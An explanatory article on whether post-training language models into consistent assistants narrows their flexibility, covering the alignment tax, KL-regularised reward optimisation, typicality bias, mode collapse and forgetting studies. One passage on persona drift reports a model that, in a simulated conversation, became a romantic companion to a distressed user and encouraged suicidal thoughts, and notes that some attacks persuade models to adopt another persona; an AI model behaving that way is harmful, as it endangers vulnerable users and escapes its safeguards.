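# Does making a language model a reliable assistant cost it flexibility?

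## What flexibility and reliability mean in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers build chat assistants from such networks in two phases. Pretraining produces a base model by training the network to predict the next token across a vast body of books, web pages, code and forum conversations. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and keeps to a recognisable character.

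A base model can continue a legal brief in the style of a lawyer and a forum post in the style of a teenager, while an assistant answers in much the same style whoever asks. Researchers disagree about how much of the base model's range is lost when it is trained to be this consistent, partly because they count different things as flexibility.

### From base model to assistant

Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a network needs a method for multiplying. In a story where Linda asks an ex-colleague for a job reference and he secretly wants the same job, a plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants.

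A base model has no tendency to treat a request as something to fulfil. In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a post-trained version of its base model GPT-3, and its researcher Jan Leike illustrated the difference with a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that GPT-3 might well continue with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and more lines of the same sort. InstructGPT's reply, printed in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". On a random web page, a line like that prompt could easily belong to a list of classroom exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise, so GPT-3's continuation was not a malfunction.

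A base model can act as an assistant if the text before the question establishes that role. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's question. The model continued in the same helpful style with no change to its parameters. Post-training makes the model answer in that style by default, without such a prompt.

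It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models write example answers to prompts, and the network trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Datasets have grown since then. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used 2.1 million examples, following the recipe of the open model family Olmo 3.

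Imitation works less well where no single answer is the right one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names safety, politeness, tone and creativity as qualities that are hard to write down as one correct response. People can still say which of two answers they prefer, and preference optimization trains the model on those judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers rank several answers to a prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, trains the language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

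Mathematics and programming allow a stricter test. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a rule that checks whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose this method over RLHF because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their training set, so they did not need a reward model, whose noise might dominate the training signal.

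A practitioner's book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), credits SFT with form, preference tuning with taste and reinforcement learning with judgment. It adds that teams working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning. The *Olmo 3* (2025) release includes a model that went from the base to reinforcement learning without SFT or preference tuning in between. "Post-training" therefore covers quite different methods, and a loss of flexibility caused by one may not occur with another.

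How much new ability these stages add is a separate question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes its procedure as one that "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That figure comes from one model family in 2022 and may not apply to current training methods.

### Four kinds of flexibility

Flexibility can mean the ability to do a task from an instruction or a few examples, with little or no direct training on it. Users rely on this ability when they bring an assistant a problem its developer did not foresee. Post-training can improve it. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting.

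Predicting arbitrary text and people is closer to what pretraining teaches. The text may be a sloppy email or a hostile review, and the person may be a survey respondent whose next answer a researcher wants to forecast. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) calls this world modeling and contrasts it with "agent modeling", in which an assistant acts toward a goal. It reports that models lose some of their ability at world modeling as RLHF teaches them agent modeling.

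Flexibility also includes variety. A request for a short story, a research hypothesis or a batch of synthetic training data has thousands of good answers, and a user may want many of them. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured variety by drawing 100 answers to the same prompt and counting the distinct valid ones. This method counts any difference in spelling or wording as a new answer, which is reasonable for short items. For longer texts, researchers also need to measure semantic diversity, the degree to which answers differ in content. Researchers usually call it mode collapse when a model's output is concentrated on a few typical answers though many would be valid.

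The fourth ability is taking other perspectives on request. A user might ask for an email in her own style, or for a particular group's views on a tax. Sorensen and colleagues call this in-context steerability and distinguish it from ordinary prompting with examples. In a translation task, the examples only bring out knowledge the model already has. To imitate one person's taste, the model must let new information in the prompt override its prior expectations. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training could damage steerability while preserving the model's ability to draw on existing knowledge, so a good score on standard tests is weak evidence of steerability.

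Steerability also differs from what a model does when nobody asks for a viewpoint. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) treats default collapse, in which one perspective dominates the answers to neutral prompts, as a separate effect. A model with a one-sided default may still switch readily when told to. A model can also be asked to match the proportions of views in a population. If 60% of people in that population support a policy, about 60% of the model's answers on their behalf should support it. Sorensen and colleagues call this distributional alignment, and it draws on both prediction and perspective-taking.

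### Two kinds of reliability

A program samples each token at random, so the same question can produce different text each time. Reliability in the first sense means that the model's behavior stays the same across runs and users even when the wording varies. It gives the same facts, follows instructions, and refuses the same requests. A company that puts a model in front of its customers needs this. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures measure average quality, which is not quite the same as consistency, but a model that makes things up about half as often is more dependable for customers.

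The second sense is staying in role under pressure. Long or emotional conversations can move a model away from its assistant persona, the helpful and steady character that post-training gives it. Researchers call this persona drift. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on simulated conversations with three open models. The models stayed in character when helping with code but drifted in therapy-like talks and debates about the nature of AI. In one case a model took on the role of a romantic companion to a user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Developers care about drift because their safeguards are largely tied to the assistant persona, and some attacks work by persuading the model to adopt a different one. Drift also matters to users because conversations with vulnerable people were among those where it occurred.

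Each kind of reliability could reduce flexibility. Training a model to behave the same way everywhere may also make it produce the same content everywhere, and training it to hold its role against manipulation may make its writing stiff when a novelist asks for a convincing villain. Neither effect is logically necessary. For example, a model could refuse the same dangerous request every time and still write many different stories.

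### Entropy, divergence, perplexity and calibration

Most of the evidence consists of measurements of four quantities, and one toy example can illustrate them all. Suppose a text stops after "Her favourite fruit was the" and only four words can follow: apple, banana, fig and pear. A base model gives each word a probability of 25%. Its post-trained version gives apple 97% and the others 1% each.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of the negative base-2 logarithm of each outcome's probability, weighted by those probabilities. The base model's entropy is 2 bits and the post-trained model's is about 0.24. Low entropy is not a fault in itself, since a model should assign all the probability to 9,716 after "347 × 28 =".

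The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for each outcome, weighted by the first distribution. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. With the post-trained model as the first distribution, the divergence here is about 1.76 bits. With the base model first, it is about 2.99 bits, because the base model spreads most of its probability over words that the post-trained model nearly rules out. RLHF commonly uses a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to its starting point.

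Negative log-likelihood scores a model's predictions against text that somebody actually wrote, and lower is better. If the next word is "fig", the base model scores 2 bits and the post-trained model scores 6.64. Perplexity puts the same measure on another scale by raising 2 to the average score per token, which gives 4 and 100 here. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a choice among four equally likely words.

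A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a calibrated model that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. If it is right on only 60 of 100 such questions, it is overconfident by 20 points. The post-trained model in the toy example is badly calibrated if "apple" completes only a quarter of real sentences of this kind. But "apple" is still a good answer for a user who asks for the name of a fruit, so a single reply may not reveal that the model puts too much probability on one word.

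### The alignment tax

What developers give up to make a model behave is usually called the alignment tax. The idea is older than chat assistants and was first about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the AI researcher and writer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a safe artificial general intelligence would need extra code and testing, and that its builders could not always take the fastest route. The version on the Alignment Forum says that a careful project would take longer than one that cut every corner, by at least 50% or two years, whichever is less. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in which the computer scientist Paul Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky.

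Some sources still use the term "alignment tax" broadly. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page includes developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes, and proposes measuring the first by the extra compute a model needs to recover its old performance. If a post-trained model matches its old score only by producing two answers and submitting the better one, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

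For a finished model, the relevant loss of flexibility is the narrow one, a loss of ability caused by training for wanted behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues saw such losses on reading comprehension, on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings and on French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced them by mixing some ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, without making labelers like the model's answers less. Alignment can also improve ability, which Askell and colleagues call an alignment bonus. They found one when their assistant prompt raised the coding scores of larger models.

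Leike adds that for most uses the tax on usability is negative, because base models are so hard to direct that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. However, these measurements of the tax mostly come from tasks with a correct answer, such as translation, and a model's translation score doesn't fall because it opens every story with the same sentence.

### Comparing a model with its own base

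To measure any loss of flexibility, researchers usually compare a post-trained model with the base model it was made from. The two share an architecture and pretraining history, so any difference between them comes from post-training or from how each is tested. Comparisons between models from different companies lack this control. For example, *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six open base models from four developers with their final post-trained versions.

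How a test presents its questions can affect a model's score. A base model may fail because it does not recognise the question as a question, and an assistant may fail because the prompt lacks the chat format it expects. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found that formatting changed scores much more than the assistant prompt did. Sorensen and colleagues guarded against the second problem by trying each post-trained model with three prompt formats and keeping its best result.

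*AntiPaSTO* (2026) shows that comparing only a base model with its final version can be misleading. It measured how well an intervention on a model's internal representations steered its answers. The Olmo 3 base model scored zero, possibly because it did not follow the test's instructions. The conversational version scored 1.8 after SFT and 0.3 at the end of post-training. Comparing only the base and final models would show a small gain but not the 83% fall after SFT.

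The OLMo and Apertus developers release checkpoints from intermediate training stages. These help, but each stage's effect is still hard to isolate because the stage starts from the model the previous one produced. To separate the effects, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares models trained along five paths, including DPO before reinforcement learning and the reverse order. Researchers can do this in an experiment, but nobody can use a commercial model's released weights to repeat its training stages in another order.

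Even when a score clearly drops, the model may still have the ability but no longer show it under ordinary prompts. The base model used for comparison has also had more than initial pretraining in some cases. Olmo 3's base model, for example, then went through midtraining and a long-context extension, and any narrowing in those stages would count as part of the baseline. Outsiders can compare an assistant with its base model only if the developer publishes the base model. The six base models in *Represented but misread* have between 4 and 12 billion parameters.

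## Why training for reliable answers narrows their range

In the fruit example, post-training raises the probability of "apple" from 25% to 97%. This can happen even if raters don't dislike figs, because reward training can turn a slight difference in score into a near-certainty, and supervised fine-tuning reproduces any narrowness in its example answers. Both effects follow from what the two methods optimize, so we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how strong they can be.

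### The reward objective and its optimum

RLHF in its usual form weighs the average reward of the model's answers against the KL divergence between the trained model and the model it started from. Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the trained model's probability of giving answer y, b(y) the base model's probability of the same answer, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the p that maximizes

average reward under p − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ b)

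Here, as in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, β is the inverse weight of the KL penalty, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure from the reward. Many other papers use β for the weight itself, so a β of 0.1 in those papers corresponds to 10 here.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this objective has exactly one maximum when the set of possible answers is finite. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The value of adding probability to answer y is r(y) − (1/β) × log(p(y)/b(y)), apart from a constant, and it must therefore be equal for all answers. Solving for p(y) gives

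p(y) = b(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model is the base model with each answer reweighted by an exponential function of its reward.

Suppose a prompt has two valid answers, the base model gives each 50%, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(1), about 2.7, giving a 73/27 split. At β = 50, the factor is exp(5), about 148, and the split is 99.3/0.7. Entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.84 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The penalty stops the first model at 73/27. Moving to 99.3/0.7 would raise its average reward by 0.049 over the even split, but at β = 10 the penalty would be 0.065.

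A reward gap of 0.1 may reflect only a slight preference among raters. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* points out that a slight majority can become a strong preference in the model for the majority view. RLHF commonly converts comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two rewards is the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is about 0.2. If the original model gives the two answers equally often, the optimal trained model gives A 55% of the time at β = 1, which matches the raters, and 88% of the time at β = 10.

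### How much variety the KL penalty protects

The penalty ties the model to a varied base, but the model can still collapse in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the formula that the penalty rules out collapse, because an exponential is never zero and so every answer the base model could give keeps some probability. The proof is sound, but it only shows that the probability is above zero. In the two-answer example with β = 1,000, the second answer keeps a probability of about one in 10 to the power of 43, so nobody would ever see it.

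That value of β is plausible. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give the same value, 0.001, as an example of a low penalty weight and say that it leaves effectively a single solution. They attribute the lost variety to optimizing the objective correctly, whichever algorithm is used. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward. Without a penalty, no strategy beats giving the highest-scoring answer every time. The KL term only counteracts this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully to prevent collapse.

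Verifiable rewards behave differently because a rule that checks the final number gives every correct answer the same score. The exponential factor is then equal for all correct answers and cancels out of their ratios, so the optimal model gives fewer wrong answers but keeps the base model's ratios among the correct ones. If the base model solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by drawing a diagram, the optimal model does too, at any β. As GX-Chen and colleagues note, weakening the penalty doesn't increase the rarer method's share of correct answers.

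### Typicality bias

When many answers are equally good, something still has to make their rewards differ. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text. They cite psychological research on the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they have met often, and on processing fluency, in which statements that are easy to read seem truer. A base model's probability for a text is a handy measure of how familiar it is, since the base model learned to predict text of all kinds. Zhang and colleagues therefore model the reward as

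r(y) = q(y) + α × log b(y)

where q(y) is the true quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

p(y) = b(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × q(y)) / Z

Among answers of equal quality, training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. This exponent is greater than 1, so the effect is the same as sampling at a lower temperature. Suppose the base model splits two equally good answers 60/40. If α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, a split of about 69/31. If β is 0.02 instead, the exponent is 6 and the split is about 92/8. An even split would stay even, so this mechanism only enlarges preferences that the base model already has.

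At the extreme, this narrowing can leave a model giving the same answer every time. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of a model asked five times for a joke about coffee. All five times, the joke was that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the answer with the higher base-model probability more helpful. When the difference in log-probability increased by one standard deviation, the odds that the more probable answer was rated more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on which of two base models supplied the probabilities. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, but they can't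 be used in the exponent above because the regression used average log-probability per token and the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer.

Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly organised answer may be both more predictable and more useful, and the regression would then count part of its merit as bias. In a second test, on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the datasets, so the tendency is not limited to human raters.

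Collecting more of the same data would not remove the bias. In discussing this work, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would still pass on their preference for conventional answers.

### Imitation copies the spread of its examples

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers. It involves no reward, so it has no mechanism for amplifying small gaps. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* explains that when a prompt has a single example answer and the network can fit it freely, the best solution gives that answer a probability of 1. Real datasets contain many similar prompts with different answers, and the model learns approximately the mixture of those answers. If 90 of 100 examples name an apple and 10 name a fig, a model that matches them exactly outputs "apple" 90% of the time.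 The entropy of its answers is 0.47 bits, the same as that of the examples, and training on a thousand more examples in the same proportions would not change it.

Developers often get their examples from other models, which makes the training mixture narrower. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) attributes much of the loss of diversity at this stage to such data. Two teacher models from related lines of training write similar solutions, and the student reproduces that small range of answers.

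On this account, SFT should also be able to widen a model's range if the examples are varied enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that it can. Depending on the model and the dataset, outputs were either more or less varied than the target distribution, and fine-tuning could bring them closer to it in both cases.

### Where in training the narrowing appears

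RLHF was the first proposed cause. In 2022, a writer using the name janus described mode collapse in an OpenAI model and blamed RLHF. The post was later corrected because the model had not been trained with RLHF, and other researchers replied that RLHF was not a special cause. Zhang and colleagues still cite the post as part of their evidence that methods like RLHF can cause mode collapse.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT more carefully in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). RLHF coped better than SFT with inputs unlike the training data, but its outputs were less varied, so it improved one of the four kinds of flexibility and reduced another. The comparison does not show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

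Karouzos and colleagues measured each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. SFT trains the Think version on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and goes through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both versions then go through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero versions go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

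They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from summarization and code to creative writing. They converted each final answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between the embeddings. The table shows how much semantic diversity remains after each stage, as a share of the base model's.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
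|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | stage skipped | stage skipped | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety occurs in SFT. Instruct loses much of its variety in DPO, and its second round of SFT increased variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. These differences make it hard to blame the loss on any one training method. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in DPO's effect to how much variety was left to remove. DPO pushes the model away from rejected answers, but when a model has already converged, the chosen and rejected answers are nearly alike, so the push is weak. The two versions end up with almost the same level of variety. Broader training data slowed the loss but did not prevent it.

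RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that training can avoid this narrowing, because these models also changed much less in other respects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model answers correctly in 56% of attempts, the RL-Zero versions in 50% to 61%, and Think in 93%. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also uses no KL penalty, so the formula for the optimum does not describe this stage. Without a penalty, any mixture of correct answers earns the full reward, and the mixture the model learns depends on chance and the details of the algorithm. On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning stage of Instruct removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's, although the average across all tasks was only 5%.

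Karouzos and colleagues suggest that raising the final level of variety will take a different objective. One of their candidates is to reverse the KL divergence, making the base model the first distribution. In the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues, a penalty of this kind changes the target distribution but can still concentrate it on a single group of high-reward answers. People often expect the penalty to preserve variety because it heavily penalizes a model for ruling out anything the base model would say.

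All these figures depend on the sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison fair, but the base model's answers would probably be more varied at 1.0.

#### Errors, wording and visible reasoning

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only, on six tasks that a program can check. On IFEval, which tests compliance with formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. On the mathematics tasks 57% to 64% remained, on the coding test MBPP 38%, and on another coding test, HumanEval, less than 10%. By this measure, a developer who wants working code has lost little of value. But Think's correct HumanEval solutions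 were still much alike by a different measure, which compares the structure of the programs.

The narrowing also makes it less useful to sample many answers to a math problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%. Think's answers were so similar that the extra 15 added almost no information, and most of them were already right.

A count of distinct words would miss most of this narrowing. On creative writing prompts, Think expressed more similar content in more varied language than the base model did. Its vocabulary score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model chose the finished Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so a user who wants one story is better off with the assistant. The RL-Zero models kept the base model's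 variety in stories and won about half of their comparisons.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this routine could have narrowed their answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models answer directly by supplying an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, but variety hardly recovered on any task, so the cause of the narrowing was already in the models' parameters.

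### Convergence already present in base models

A base model's output can look varied because nobody has prompted it to write like an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tests this idea with metaphors. Given "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the base model of Llama 3.1 8B produced comparisons ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, without any post-training, 87% of the model's completions compared time to a river. With the same addition, the base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of completions.

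Time was an extreme case. In the same condition, the most common image for hope made up only 29% to 34% of completions, although the alternatives (a light, a candle, a lighthouse) were similar.

In a second experiment, Fortier and colleagues tested what SFT adds. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general instruction examples and 30 metaphors about other topics, chosen to avoid suggesting images for the topics under study. The model still developed clear favourites for four of the five topics. They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. The model's existing favourite rose to between 48% and 92% of outputs when the added metaphor used it, while the sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12% when it was added instead. A single example of a deliberately odd metaphor, in which time is a sandwich, had no detectable effect, and the river remained the most common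 image at 48%.

They conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. The claim that SFT can't introduce convergence is too strong, since they report that the model learned an odd metaphor from five to seven repetitions, well under 1% of their small training set. Production datasets contain millions of examples, often written by a few models with their own habits, and can easily repeat an image more often than that. The experiments also cover only one kind of task, and the fine-tuning experiments use only one base model.

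The first half holds up better and fits the theory of typicality bias, in which training strengthens preferences the base model already has. It also makes the gap between a base model and an assistant harder to interpret. Part of that gap is the difference between an assistant's answers and text in general, which would exist even if post-training only made the assistant's role permanent. Still, post-training seems to influence which cliché is most common, because the dominant image for some topics changed between the Llama base model, the researchers' fine-tuned version and the assistant released by Meta.

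Fortier and colleagues also compared training stages in larger assistants. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, an assistant family built on Llama 3.1. After SFT, the answers were already close to paraphrases of each other, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only modestly more similar. They left out the base models because a base model needs special prompts to answer at all, so the comparison doesn't show how much SFT contributed to the similarity.

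### Random choice and fiction

When a model is asked to pick a number at random, no number is better than another, so there is no legitimate basis for rewarding one more than the rest. If a base model asked for a number from 1 to 10 picks 7 in 28% of cases and each of the others in 8%, the exponent of 2 from the typicality example raises the share of 7s to 58%. A user who asks once won't notice the bias, but a program that relies on the model for random draws will get badly skewed data.

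Studies of real models have found effects in the predicted direction. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), West and Potts found that base models outperformed their aligned versions on tasks that require unpredictable output, including creative writing. A more reliable assistant can therefore be less useful when the user needs unpredictable output.

Fiction is harder to judge because variety is only one of its merits. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared human authors' story endings with continuations written by four checkpoints of OLMo 32B. The stories came from The New Yorker (3,023), a writing workshop (230) and a self-publishing website (100). Each checkpoint received the first 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of a story and wrote five continuations.

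The models' pacing became more even with training. Human writers linger on a subject and then jump to another, so the distance in meaning from one sentence to the next varies a good deal. For New Yorker writers, the standard deviation of these distances was 10.5% of their mean. That figure was 8% lower for the base model, 15% lower for the SFT model, and about 22% lower for the models after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The final model did not move through its subjects more slowly, even though its steps were more uniform.

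A second measurement used a classifier to label the main emotion of each sentence. The table gives approximate shares for The New Yorker stories.

| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Post-training changed the model's stories from overly dramatic to subdued. The final model is closer than the base model to human writers in its shares of conflict and surprise, and about equally far from them in its share of neutral sentences. *Narrative Flattening* describes each of these shares as farther from the human level after post-training, but the numbers don't support that. In two of three other model families, the assistant's combined share of conflict and surprise was within six percentage points of the human writers' 41%, down from 68% in the base model.

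The evidence on style is stronger. Across stories, the base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, so some narrowing brought it closer to them. After SFT the variance was 0.84 times the human level, and after DPO it was 0.49 times. The model's overall style also moved away from the authors', from a distance of 0.25 for the base model to 0.52 for the final one, on a standard measure for comparing two collections of texts. The three groups of human stories were as much as 0.61 apart on the same measure, but the final model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart. It continued a New Yorker story and a website story in practically the same style, even when given 90% of the original.

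Preference training seems to have caused much of this narrowing. The variance among the five continuations of a single opening fell to 0.83 times the base model's level after SFT, and then to about 0.4 times that level after the later stages. The second drop is also easier to interpret. The base model received only the story's opening, while the other three models received an instruction in chat format, so the first drop mixes the effect of SFT with that of a new prompt.

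*Narrative Flattening* reports that the final model departs more from The New Yorker's stories, which were professionally edited, than from either of the other groups. This answers the objection that the model only does what an editor does to a manuscript by cutting melodrama and evening out the style. The study doesn't show whether readers mind, because it measured texts and didn't survey readers.

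## Whether skills learned in pretraining are lost or only suppressed

Besides narrowing a model's answers, post-training may weaken skills such as reading, translation and calculation, and scores on tests with a correct answer sometimes fall. Training may have overwritten the parameters that supported a skill, so that the skill is lost. Or the skill may only be suppressed, meaning that the parameters still support it but the model no longer uses it under the test's prompts. A better prompt or a little more training can bring back a suppressed skill, but a developer has to teach a lost one again.

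### The first regressions

The classic example of an alignment tax is the drop in InstructGPT's scores on reading comprehension and translation. The reward did not depend on how well the model predicted a French news article, and Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the drop by mixing pretraining updates into RLHF.

This remedy works during training, so its success doesn't show what happened to the skills in the model trained without the extra text. The text may have protected the parameters that supported those skills, or it may only have kept the model using them.

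The regressions probably harmed OpenAI's customers little. Only 2.6% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data were questions about a supplied text, like those in the reading comprehension tests, while 45.6% were requests for new writing. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred the resulting models to a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline in under 30% of comparisons, compared with 73% for InstructGPT.

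### Counting answers lost and gained

A test average can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers cancel out newly wrong ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question. It counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a training stage and wrongly afterwards, and as a gain if the reverse happened.

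Most of these questions are multiple choice, so some of the changes are due to luck. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right before training and 700 right after, but 100 answers change from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Three in four guesses fail, so 300 wrong answers imply about 100 correct guesses. If 30% of answers are wrong after training, about 30 of those correct guesses will turn wrong by chance. Subtracting these from the 100 answers that changed from right to wrong leaves 70 forgotten, or 7% of the test, even though the overall score is unchanged.

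The correction does not account for questions that a model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. A question that the model answers correctly half the time would go from right to wrong in a quarter of comparisons even if training changed nothing. Some of the measured forgetting and gains may therefore be noise.

Harmon and colleagues applied the count to nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, on 12 public benchmarks. Turning base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families into assistants caused low to moderate forgetting and clear gains in mathematics. Training base models to reason caused similar forgetting and larger gains, especially in mathematics and logic. Earlier research on sequential training had led them to expect far more forgetting. Training finished assistants further on reasoning changed little when the dataset was small. With large datasets the results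 varied, and training on narrow coding data caused a good deal of forgetting and little gain.

The largest losses from assistant training were in categories labelled culture and knowledge, but the culture category has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. The knowledge category includes counting objects and a reading comprehension test. The result is therefore weak evidence that post-training erases knowledge of culture in general.

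Some of the forgetting also depended on the prompt. Harmon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on code. When they gave it questions in a chat format, it might answer one about a US president and then add a block of code containing more answers, so the scoring program could not reliably find the intended one. Its apparent forgetting was large in this format and much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples. The parameters were the same in both tests, so much of the apparent loss was a failure to answer in the expected form. Other coding models gave a number when the test required an option's letter.

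The same caution applies to the gains, since Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement after post-training to better use of existing knowledge.

### Ability, default behaviour and format

A formatting error can look like lost knowledge, so it helps to score the two separately. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) divides 28 existing benchmarks into three groups, which cover what a model can do when well prompted, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions, keeps to formats and handles long exchanges.

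They started with seven finished assistants and trained them further for legal or medical work, as a company might. Their results therefore describe a second round of post-training, and the baseline already includes the damage done in turning a base model into an assistant. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field. The table gives average changes from the starting models after SFT on the legal data.

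| Measure | Group | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | Ability | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Coverage of relevant content | Default | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | Default | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
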